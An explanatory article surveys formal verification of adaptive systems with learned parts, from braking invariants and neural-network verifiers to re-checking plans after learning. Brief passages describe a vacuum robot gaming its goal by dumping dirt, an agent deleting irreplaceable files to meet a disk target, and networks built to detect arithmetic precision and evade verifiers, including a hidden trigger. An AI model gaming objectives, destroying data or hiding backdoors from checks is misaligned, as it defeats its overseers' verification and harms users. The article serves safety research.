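# Formal verification of safety for adaptive systems with learned components

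## What it means to prove that a learning system is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precise requirement in every case the model covers. Testing checks only some of those cases and can miss ones nobody thought to try. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and it has also worked for some software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program on which all the others run. The developers of seL4 checked it against a formal specification to obtain a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

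People wrote the code of seL4, but many newer machines contain a *learned component*, a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. Some are also *adaptive systems*, which change their own behaviour after they go into use. Engineers would like a guarantee like seL4's for these machines too, but it is much less obvious what it would consist of.

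For example, a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse must never hit the people who work in the same aisles.

### The parts of a proof

To prove that the robot meets this requirement, an engineer needs a model of the system, a specification, and a sound argument that links the two. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defines a proof as formal if it is detailed enough for a computer to check. An informal proof only has to convince an intelligent, sceptical human.

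The model describes mathematically what the system can do. A robot's behaviour depends on the floor it drives on and the people it has to avoid, so the model must also cover the robot's surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) therefore lists three inputs to a verification tool: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment and the property Φ that the engineer wants to establish. The tool reports whether the system satisfies Φ in that environment. If it doesn't, the tool typically supplies a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that violates Φ.

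The specification, Φ, states precisely what the system must always or never do. "Never hit a person" is not precise enough, because a worker can walk into a parked robot and no controller can prevent that. A provable version might require that the robot never be moving at the moment of contact. Much of the work is this kind of rewriting. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck" in which the requirements for machines with learned components are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and the unspoken expectations of experts. Existing standards sometimes help. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated warehouse where researchers turned rules from existing human–robot collaboration standards into a minimum distance between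 an overhead robot and a human operator, which software could then check.

Proving that a system meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy that goal by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The goal should have mentioned how clean the floor is. Nobody can verify the specification itself in the same way, because there is no separate formal definition of desirable behavior to check it against.

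A checking method has *soundness* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. A sound method may still fail to prove that a safe system is safe, and Seshia and his co-authors expect the general problem to be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance of it. Because soundness permits such failures, engineers who don't know exactly how the surroundings behave let the environment model *E* include more behaviour than can really occur. A proof that covers everything in *E* also covers the real behaviour.

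### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. Lamport's 1977 paper divided program properties into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as a robot touching a person while it is moving. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as every parcel eventually reaching its shelf. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that every correctness property of a single run combines the two, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

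The distinction between safety and liveness matters because a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the safety property, and only the liveness property rules that design out. "Every parcel arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand that something good happen. Once ten minutes pass without a parcel, the run has violated the property, and nothing that happens later can change that.

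### Searching and deducing

One of the two classic ways to construct the argument is *model checking*, which searches every reachable state of a model. Suppose two robots share a one-lane aisle. A model checker can go through every combination of positions they can reach and confirm that they are never both in the aisle. In *Model Checking* (2009), Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who shared a Turing Award for the method, write this property as G¬(C₁ ∧ C₂), "at all times, not both C₁ and C₂". Farrell and colleagues report that model checking has been used on the decision rules of Care-O-bot, a household robot.

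Model checking searches a system's states automatically and produces counterexamples, which engineers value for finding bugs. But a system of *n* components with *m* states each may have *mⁿ* states overall. Ten robots with a hundred positions each give 10²⁰ combinations, while a checker that stores states one by one can handle around a million. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis call this the state explosion problem. Since the 1980s, much of the field's work has aimed to avoid it by dropping detail from the model or representing huge sets of states compactly.

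In *theorem proving*, a person or a program uses rules of logic, rather than search, to derive the specification from the model. This method can handle infinitely many states, which is useful when the states are distances and speeds. The proof usually uses an *inductive invariant*, a formula that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. If the invariant implies the specification, the system can never violate it.

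The braking rule of the warehouse robot shows how this works. Let *d* be the distance to a person standing still in the aisle ahead, *v* the robot's speed and *b* its braking deceleration. Braking to a halt from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2*b*, so the natural invariant is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

While the robot brakes, *d* shrinks at rate *v*, and so does *v*²/2*b*. The gap between them stays constant and the inequality survives. Acceleration is the dangerous case. If the controller makes a decision only every *T* seconds and the robot can accelerate at up to *A*, it might speed up for a whole cycle before it gets another chance to brake. The controller may therefore permit acceleration only when

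$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A T^2}{2}+vT\right),$$

and must brake otherwise. The added term is the ground the robot covers during the cycle plus the longer braking distance from its new, higher speed. With a speed of 2 m/s, braking of 2 m/s², acceleration of 1 m/s² and ten decisions a second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop and about 1.31 metres before it may accelerate. A robot that starts at rest and obeys the rule always satisfies the invariant, and the invariant allows *d* to reach zero only when *v* is zero. That is the specification.

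Real proofs of this type go much further. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a theorem prover called KeYmaera to cover moving obstacles, uncertain sensors and imperfect motors. It also contains liveness proofs, which show that the safety rules leave the robot enough freedom to reach its goal and get through intersections.

### The same robot with learned parts

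The braking proof took *d* as given. Now suppose that the robot gets *d* from a *learned distance estimator*, a neural network that estimates the distance to the nearest person from a camera image. Suppose also that a learned planner chooses the robot's routes and speeds, and that a nightly training run updates the planner on the day's logs to make deliveries faster. The specification is unchanged, but the proof now fails in several places, for separate reasons.

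The proof can tolerate some error in the estimator. If the estimate is always within ε of the true distance, the controller can subtract ε from the estimate and apply the old rule. But someone has to prove that the error stays within ε for every image the camera might deliver. With a hand-written program, an engineer can find the branch that deals with dark images and attach a claim to it. Lamport's method worked like this, with an assertion at each point of a flowchart. A neural network has a long list of numerical weights instead of such branches, and no single weight stands for "person" or "dark". Seshia and his colleagues note that modelling a large network is hard even after its training has stopped.

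The missing logic affects the specification as well as the model. It is hard to write a formula that picks out exactly those images that show a person three metres away. The Berkeley essay raises the same problem for a car's module that tells humans from other objects, and suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is easy to write down and doesn't mention the network, but the network is still inside *S*, so a proof of the requirement has to account for it. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series on autonomous systems, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) instead treat the modules separately. They think formal proof may be possible for a control module, whereas the checking of neural-network perception "would necessarily be statistical".

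The planner also changes after the proof, which would be a problem even if its logic were perfectly readable. If engineers verify the robot on Monday, their theorem covers only Monday's planner, and by Tuesday the robot is running a different one. Seshia and his co-authors say engineers can either account for the learner's future changes in advance or verify incrementally as the changes arrive. The report on the Assured Autonomy workshops describes this kind of change as perhaps the most remarkable difference between autonomous systems and conventional safety-critical ones. It recommends that engineers stop designing, verifying and deploying in sequence and instead "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design".

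A change in one part can also undermine a proof about another. Suppose the estimator's weights are frozen and its error bound holds for images from the main aisles. If the new planner takes a shortcut past the loading doors, where low sun shines into the camera, the bound no longer covers the images the estimator receives. Farrell and colleagues point out that requirements change too, because experience in use, new laws and changing public attitudes can all lead engineers to revisit the properties they originally specified.

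Engineers also know the warehouse itself only in part. The invariant contains the number *b*, which depends on the floor. A film of oil that halves the braking force doubles the stopping distance from 1 metre to 2. The proof also assumed a person standing still, but people step out from between shelves. Widening *E* to include everything that might happen is the cautious way to preserve soundness, but if a person may appear anywhere at any instant, only a robot that never moves can pass. Seshia and his colleagues observe that very permissive models of the environment worked well for device drivers and for the protocols that keep a processor's memory copies consistent, because the boundary between system and surroundings was well defined. For a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may be unable even to list the relevant variables, and such a model yields so many spurious bug reports that verification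 becomes useless.

According to Russell and his co-authors, a verification result is always a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Traditional software runs on a machine whose workings the designer knows, so φ is rarely in doubt. For a robot, φ consists of claims about floors, lighting and people, which are harder to be sure of.

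A system can be proved correct and still fail because the proof relies on a wrong model of the world, a problem that predates machine learning. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described how the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States on 5 October 1960. The radar signals were in fact reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the alarm, because such a proof relates a program to a model, and no comparable theory relates the model to the world. Learning makes this gap harder to ignore, partly because engineers tend to use learned components exactly where they could not describe the environment in advance.

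Researchers have responded in very different ways. Some freeze the trained network's weights and prove a property, such as the error bound ε, for every input in a defined set. Others practise *re-verification*, checking the specification again after each nightly change. A third approach leaves the learner unproved and verifies a *runtime guard*, a small trusted program that monitors the learned component and can override it. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, recommends monitoring of this general kind as a complement to formal methods, which depend on complete models and static assumptions. Advocates of *world models*, mathematical descriptions of the environment that predict the effects of the system's actions, want to prove safety against such a description. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes using verification to continually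 calibrate a learned world model against the real environment. Engineers who expect proof to fall short gather statistical evidence of how often the system fails and build it into an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Still others model the group in which the machine operates. They study how far people trust the machine and accept it as a member of their group, how large populations of machines behave in aggregate, or which *norms* (rules of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow) and *institutions* (sets of rules with the roles, records and enforcement that make them effective) keep artificial agents in check. Some of these researchers offer their models to supplement proof, and others to replace it.

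## Proving properties of the trained network itself

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and the next layer does the same with the results. The networks that engineers usually try to verify have no loops, pointers or changing memory, so in some ways they are simpler than the seL4 kernel. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, the computer scientist calls a trained network "just a mathematical function".

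It is possible to prove something about such a function without knowing what the individual weights mean. Tacchella's method bounds the output for a whole range of inputs at once, though he acknowledges that it does not show which neuron carries out which rule. The warehouse robot's engineers could, in principle, prove that the distance estimator is never off by more than ε without finding the part of the network that responds to people.

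### Abstraction and refinement

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) gave an early proof of this kind in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to predict the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. The specification required the prediction to stay within a stated range for all joint angles.

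The network had three hidden neurons, each using the S-shaped logistic curve σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). Exact reasoning about such curves runs into undecidability, so Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the curve in a staircase of boxes. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4. Over a step of width *p* the curve therefore rises by at most *p*/4, and a box of that height is sure to contain it. Their program then runs a loop:

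1. Build an abstract network, in which boxes of width *p* replace the curve.
2. Ask a constraint solver for a set of inputs whose abstract output leaves the permitted range.
3. If there is none, stop. The real network is safe too, because its outputs always lie inside the abstract ones.
4. If the solver finds one, run the real network on the midpoint of that set. If the real output leaves the range, stop and report the network as unsafe.
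5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, an artefact of boxes that are too coarse. Divide *p* by 1.1 and return to step 1.

The network's typical error was 2.4 centimetres, which Pulina and Tacchella say most users would find very satisfactory. Yet the loop found joint angles for which the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17. The tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 metres, which took eleven rounds and about six seconds; at ±0.55, the solver found a real violation.

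Spurious counterexamples helped repair the network. When the researchers added one to the training data, with the correct answer from the simulator, and retrained the network, they could prove a range of ±0.40 metres. Adding a second reduced the range to ±0.355 metres. Randomly chosen extra examples helped much less. But retraining sometimes broke a guarantee that had held before, which is one reason engineers have to check a system again after each change.

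Finer boxes take the solver much longer. With *p* = 0.5, it took 0.13 seconds for an easy range. With *p* = 0.05 it took 30 seconds, and with *p* = 0.005 about 27 hours. The network had three hidden neurons in each case. The loop may also never end, since each refinement can produce another spurious counterexample.

A smaller example shows where the imprecision comes from. Most current networks use the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), instead of the logistic curve. Take

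$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

The two terms in *y* are always equal, so their difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic, which records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, puts both terms between 0 and 1 and so puts *y* between −1 and 1. That bound is sound but loose, because it ignores the fact that the terms are equal and allows for the first to be 0 while the second is 1.

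Splitting the input range into five cells restores part of the lost connection between the two terms, because both must now come from the same cell. For *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, both terms lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so *y* lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The other four cells give the same bounds on *y*, which proves that the bounds hold over the whole input range. Fifty cells would give ±0.02, but no finite number of cells gives exactly 0.

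Dividing the input space into cells works when there are few inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into five intervals gives 3,125 cells, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and 5³⁰⁷² cells are far too many to check. Other methods simplify the network instead. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* replaces a large network with a smaller one, built so that any property proved of the small network also holds for the large one. If a counterexample applies to the small network but not the large one, the method restores some of the detail.

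### Exact solving

ReLU makes exact answers possible because it consists of two straight pieces. In any region of inputs where every neuron stays on one side of zero, the network is linear, and linear programming finds its most extreme output. But a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of sides to check.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem of proving properties of a trained network, with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, as its test case. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter and scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

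Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. It first treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables that may violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem only when the same neuron keeps violating the rule, with one case for inputs above zero and one for inputs below, so it usually avoids checking most combinations of cases.

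Some of the original checks took days or never finished, but verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

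Katz and his colleagues also proved that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. It is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known algorithm solves every case of such a problem quickly. The idea of the proof is to hide a logic puzzle inside a network. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, for false or true. The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1-b) - c\big)$$

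outputs 0 if "*a* or not-*b* or *c*" is true and 1 if it is false. One neuron per clause, plus a few that detect inputs other than 0 and 1, make a network that can reach a certain output only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this type.

This result is about the worst case. Edoardo Manino, one of the competition's organisers, turned 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks of this sort to test verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that three tools solved every one. But neither competition provides a way to tell in advance which networks will be easy.

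### Linear bounds and branching

The most successful verifiers now combine cheap bounds with case splits. They replace each neuron's curve with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If a neuron's input *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The verifier substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has bounded the network's output between two linear functions of the original inputs, whose extreme values over a box are easy to compute. Unlike intervals, the lines preserve how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the example above, where *x* is never negative, ReLU(*x*) is *x*, so the bounds give *x* − *x* = 0 without any cutting.

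Suppose *x* runs from −1 to 1 instead. The upper line is now (*x* + 1)/2 and the lower line is α*x*. Setting α to 0 or 1 proves only that *y* is at most 1, while α = ½ gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = \frac12,$$

and, by symmetry, *y* ≥ −½. The slope of the lower line is thus worth tuning. The remaining error disappears if the verifier splits the problem at zero. For negative *x* both terms are 0, and for positive *x* both are *x*, so *y* = 0 in each case. Two well-chosen cases have achieved more than any number of equal cells.

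The CROWN family of methods automates these steps. CROWN computes the linear bounds, α-CROWN tunes the slopes with the kind of gradient method used to train networks, and β-CROWN uses the condition from each split when computing the bounds. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and won the competition in 2025 and 2026. The NP-completeness result still applies to it, because each split can double the number of cases.

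### How much the verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or produce an input that violates it. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track of 2026. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

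The share solved varies widely between test sets. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six of them, where "solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Test set | Year | Parameters | Property | Time per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 2026 | 13,000 | sensible advice in a given kind of encounter | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2026 | 2.5–3.8 million | same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
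| Distance estimation on generated images | 2026 | 0.5–68 million | estimate close to the intended distance | about 17 min on average | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 2025 | 138 million | same label after small pixel changes | at most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 2025 | 68,000–76,000 | same label after small pixel changes | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 2025 | 4,000 | same label for paraphrases | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |

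How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer problems also exclude any that a basic method could already solve. The sentence classifiers supply nearly a third of the problems in the main track, so the 94% depends heavily on very small networks.

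Progress on fixed problems is still real. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, α,β-CROWN went from 64.5% in 2025 to 80% a year later.

The more serious limitation is how little many of these properties cover. They concern *local robustness*, which means that the label stays the same for every image within a small distance of one particular photograph. This is easy to specify and avoids having to define "person" in terms of pixels, but it covers only images close to the ones somebody chose. One test set for indoor robots is used to check whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, and one example of the movement allowed is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a warehouse robot covers in a few microseconds.

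Engineers can make networks easier to verify by including the computed bounds in the training objective, but this lowers their accuracy. Kaulen trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the test images were classified both correctly and robustly under changes of 2/255 in each pixel's brightness. For changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this training, about 5% of 60,000 checks across six networks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

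### Networks in a feedback loop

A bound on one output is not enough to prove that a robot won't hit someone, because each output changes the robot's speed and position, and therefore the network's next input. *Closed-loop reachability* accounts for this feedback. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, computes every command the network might give, applies the equations of motion to get the next set of states, and repeats. If none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe for that many steps.

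Errors in the bounds now also feed back into the next step's calculation. Suppose a robot is between 2 and 3 metres from a wall and a network sets its speed, once per second, to half the remaining distance. After one second the true distance is between 1 and 1.5 metres. Interval arithmetic gives a speed between 1 and 1.5 metres per second, then subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance and the lowest speed from the longest, which gives a range from 0.5 to 2 metres. One step later the computed range is −0.5 to 1.75 metres, so the verifier reports a possible crash even though the real robot is still at least half a metre from the wall.

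As in the ReLU example, intervals lose the link between speed and distance. Tools for closed loops therefore use shapes that preserve such links. Ladner and colleagues describe one such tool, CORA, which uses *zonotopes*, a type of slanted box, and can check whether a network keeps a car at a safe distance over a set period. Closed-loop verification is a much smaller field than single-network verification. In 2026, four tools competed on 12 closed-loop systems.

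An inductive invariant, like the one in the braking proof, avoids the step-by-step calculation and can prove safety with no time limit. Researchers train a second network, a *safety certificate*, to supply the invariant, and the verifier then checks it. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a third tool, NeuralSAT, settled all 12 certificate problems, finding six certificates valid and six faulty. The systems had between two and six state variables, so they were much simpler than a crowded warehouse.

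Camera images are harder, because someone has to describe how each state of the world looks. Researchers at Stony Brook University trained a generator to do this. It draws a road scene from five inputs: the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the scenery. They joined the generator to the network that estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has five inputs instead of thousands, and a verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

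That is almost exactly the property the warehouse robot needs. But the proof holds only for pictures the generator can draw, which may not include ones with low sun coming through the loading doors. The generator now defines the hard part of the specification, and nobody has verified it against the real world.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply computed values together and pass the results through exponentials, while a ReLU network only adds, scales and sets negative values to zero. Linear bounds exist for the attention operations too, but they are looser, and the looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

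The competition's vision transformers are far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters. They have two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to check. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tool still solved only 62.5% of the problems, which allowed pixel changes of at most 1/255.

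The sentence classifiers in the table come closer to language, but only a small part of each is verified. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer sorts these lists into two classes, for example by whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a machine. The verifier checks only the small network, not the language model, on a box that contains a sentence and its known paraphrases. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found violations in 647 of the 1,080 cases, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist them.

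Work on verifying whole language models is at an early stage. Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT* (2026) aims to represent sets of values in a way that suits large GPT models. Verification would also require a formal specification, which is easy to write for a property like "the next word stays the same if one letter changes" but hard for one like "the answer helps nobody build a weapon".

A different approach uses knowledge of how a network works to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes about 16.8 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the count by 64.

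If a researcher finds that a network outputs the largest number in a list by attending most to that number and then copying it, a proof can bound those two steps separately without checking most of the possible lists. Gross and his colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

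So interpretability might avoid the computation that exhaustive proof requires, but a real network never matches the discovered algorithm exactly. Its weights contain small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a sound proof has to assume that they all combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and identify their accumulation as a key challenge. The problem would presumably get worse in deeper networks, and nobody has a compact proof for a model in actual use. The guarantee is also weaker than the ones above, because it covers how often the network is right and doesn't rule out any particular failure.

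### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

All these methods treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. A theorem about the real-valued function may therefore not hold for the program that actually runs.

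The organisers of VNN-COMP met this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. The rule for accepting counterexamples changed the results considerably. Under the strict rule, the tool NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 classifiers with 190 claimed proofs. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, NNV received 19 penalties for wrong answers and its score on that test set fell from 100 to 0. Rounding may not explain all 19, since NNV can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

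One response is to round every bound outwards, so that the computed range is guaranteed to contain the exact one. The French tool PyRAT does this when it runs on ordinary processors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) object in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this range encloses the exact real-number output, while the deployed machine produces a rounded one. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

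For an honestly trained network, a safety margin is probably enough to cover rounding errors. If a proof shows that the distance estimator is within 10 centimetres of the truth, and rounding can shift its output by at most a tenth of a millimetre, the robot's controller can subtract 10.01 centimetres from each estimate. Engineers still have to establish the rounding limit, but that is a simpler calculation. If a supplier might have deliberately hidden a trigger in the rounding, they would have to verify the exact program on the exact hardware, which is much harder.

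Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 properties that its designers knew to be false but whose counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. Researchers are therefore developing verifiers that write out each proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition, though a tool could still win in 2026 without producing them.

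## Re-checking the system after every change

Retraining can break a guarantee, as it did for Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm. The natural remedy is to check every new version before using it and keep the old one if the check fails.

The argument that checking every change is enough uses induction. If the first version meets the specification and every accepted change preserves it, then every version that runs meets it. The braking proof had the same structure, with control cycles in place of updates. The argument requires a sound check that stays the same throughout. A system that also rewrote its own checker would face the limits Löb's theorem places on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

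If the planner changes once a night and the check takes an hour, engineers can run the whole check again. Re-checking is harder when a system has to adapt in the middle of a task and can't wait that long.

### Checking each action

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) called for a credible and computationally tractable way to make autonomous agents obey Isaac Asimov's rule against harming people. They wanted this before anyone released such agents into the real world. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files.

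Weld and Etzioni considered making the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless, but they rejected this as intractable and instead restricted what a user can forbid. The constraint *dont-disturb(C)* means that no action may make *C* false where it was true at the start. To protect files, *C* could be "this file still exists or there is a copy on tape". Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting a file that has no copy would violate the constraint, so the planner must either back up the file first or leave it in place. The comparison is quick because its running time grows only with the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

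A *dont-disturb* constraint overrides the user's orders. A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires the agent to clean up after itself unless this conflicts with the user's orders. Both require someone to list the harms in advance. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows the world completely, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has predictable effects.

### A lander and two rovers

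Their agent makes plans but doesn't learn. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first published in 2000) responds to the call for agents that rewrite their own plans while they operate. Each agent's plan is a *finite-state automaton*, which consists of a list of states, the actions the agent may take in each, and rules for which state comes next.

Her running example is a mission to another planet. A far rover, F, collects samples and hands them to an intermediate rover, I, which takes them to a lander, L. The lander also transmits data to Earth. Its next state depends on its own action and on what rover I does at the same moment:

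| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if I receives | Next state if I delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | transmit | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Transmitting | pause | Pausing | Transmitting |
| Pausing | pause | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Receiving | receive | Transmitting | Receiving |

The specification requires that Rover I never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and that whenever F delivers, the lander eventually receives. Both properties involve more than one agent, so a model checker has to search the *product* of the three plans, in which each state combines one state from each plan. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which makes 12 combinations. Gordon's model checker confirmed both properties, which she says most readers could not do by looking at the plans.

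Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its allowed actions. This change is safe without rerunning the model checker, because every sequence of actions that the new plan permits was already possible under the old one. If all the old sequences satisfied the specification, the remaining ones do too.

Suppose instead that the lander learns to keep transmitting, perhaps to clear a backlog. In the first row of the table, "Receiving" becomes "Transmitting". This change can violate the first property, even though the lander takes no new action and enters no new state. One way for rover I to enter its delivering state is to receive samples from F while the lander transmits. Under the old plan, the lander moved to Receiving at that moment, so it could not transmit during the delivery, but under the new plan it stays in Transmitting. Rover I's only available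 action is then to deliver, and the lander may transmit at the same time, which violates the property.

### Which changes are safe in advance

Gordon proved general results about such changes, which she calls learning operators. The table separates agents that all follow one joint plan from agents that each keep and modify their own.

| Change to a plan | "Never" properties, joint plan | "Eventually" properties, joint plan | Either type, separate plans |
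|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an action or transition, or narrow a transition's condition | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition, or make the agent stay where it is | preserved | may fail | may fail |
| Add an action or transition, or widen a condition | may fail | may fail | may fail |

The changes in the middle row add no new states or actions to a joint plan, so nothing forbidden becomes reachable. But they can create a loop in which the agent waits forever and the required response never comes. With separate plans, even the "never" properties may fail, as they did when the lander kept transmitting.

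Deletion is safe even when it leaves a plan that permits no sequence of actions. Such a plan satisfies every property, including the "eventually" ones, because there is no sequence to violate them. Gordon notes that the learner must check separately that the plan is not useless. An agent that may only delete and narrow also cannot learn to do anything new, which is often the purpose of adapting.

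### Re-checking only what changed

Other changes need a new check, but the check can often skip most of the plan. If the lander changes one entry in its table, this directly affects only the joint states that contain the changed state. *Incremental re-verification* starts from the affected states that the original search had reached, follows the altered action first, and then explores the states reachable from there. The old proof still holds for anything that could happen only before the change took effect.

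Some checks are shorter still. Suppose a transition's condition in a joint plan is widened to allow one more action. For a "never" property, it is enough to check whether the new action is forbidden. For an "eventually" property, Gordon uses a few tests of whether the new action could start an obligation or replace an action needed to fulfil one.

She tested these methods on random plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 joint states. The times below are averages over 30 runs on a workstation from that time.

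| Change | Property | Full re-check | Incremental re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one entry, separate plans | never | 0.40 s | 0.002 s |
| Any one entry, separate plans | eventually | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| Widened condition, joint plan | never | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s |
| Widened condition, joint plan | eventually | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

The paper's best-known result, a speedup of about half a billion times, comes from the last row. That row compares a handful of local tests with an exhaustive search for "eventually" violations, and only for one type of change. No bad change passes the local tests, but half of their results at this size were false alarms. Gordon replies that an agent could try many alternative changes in the time one full check takes.

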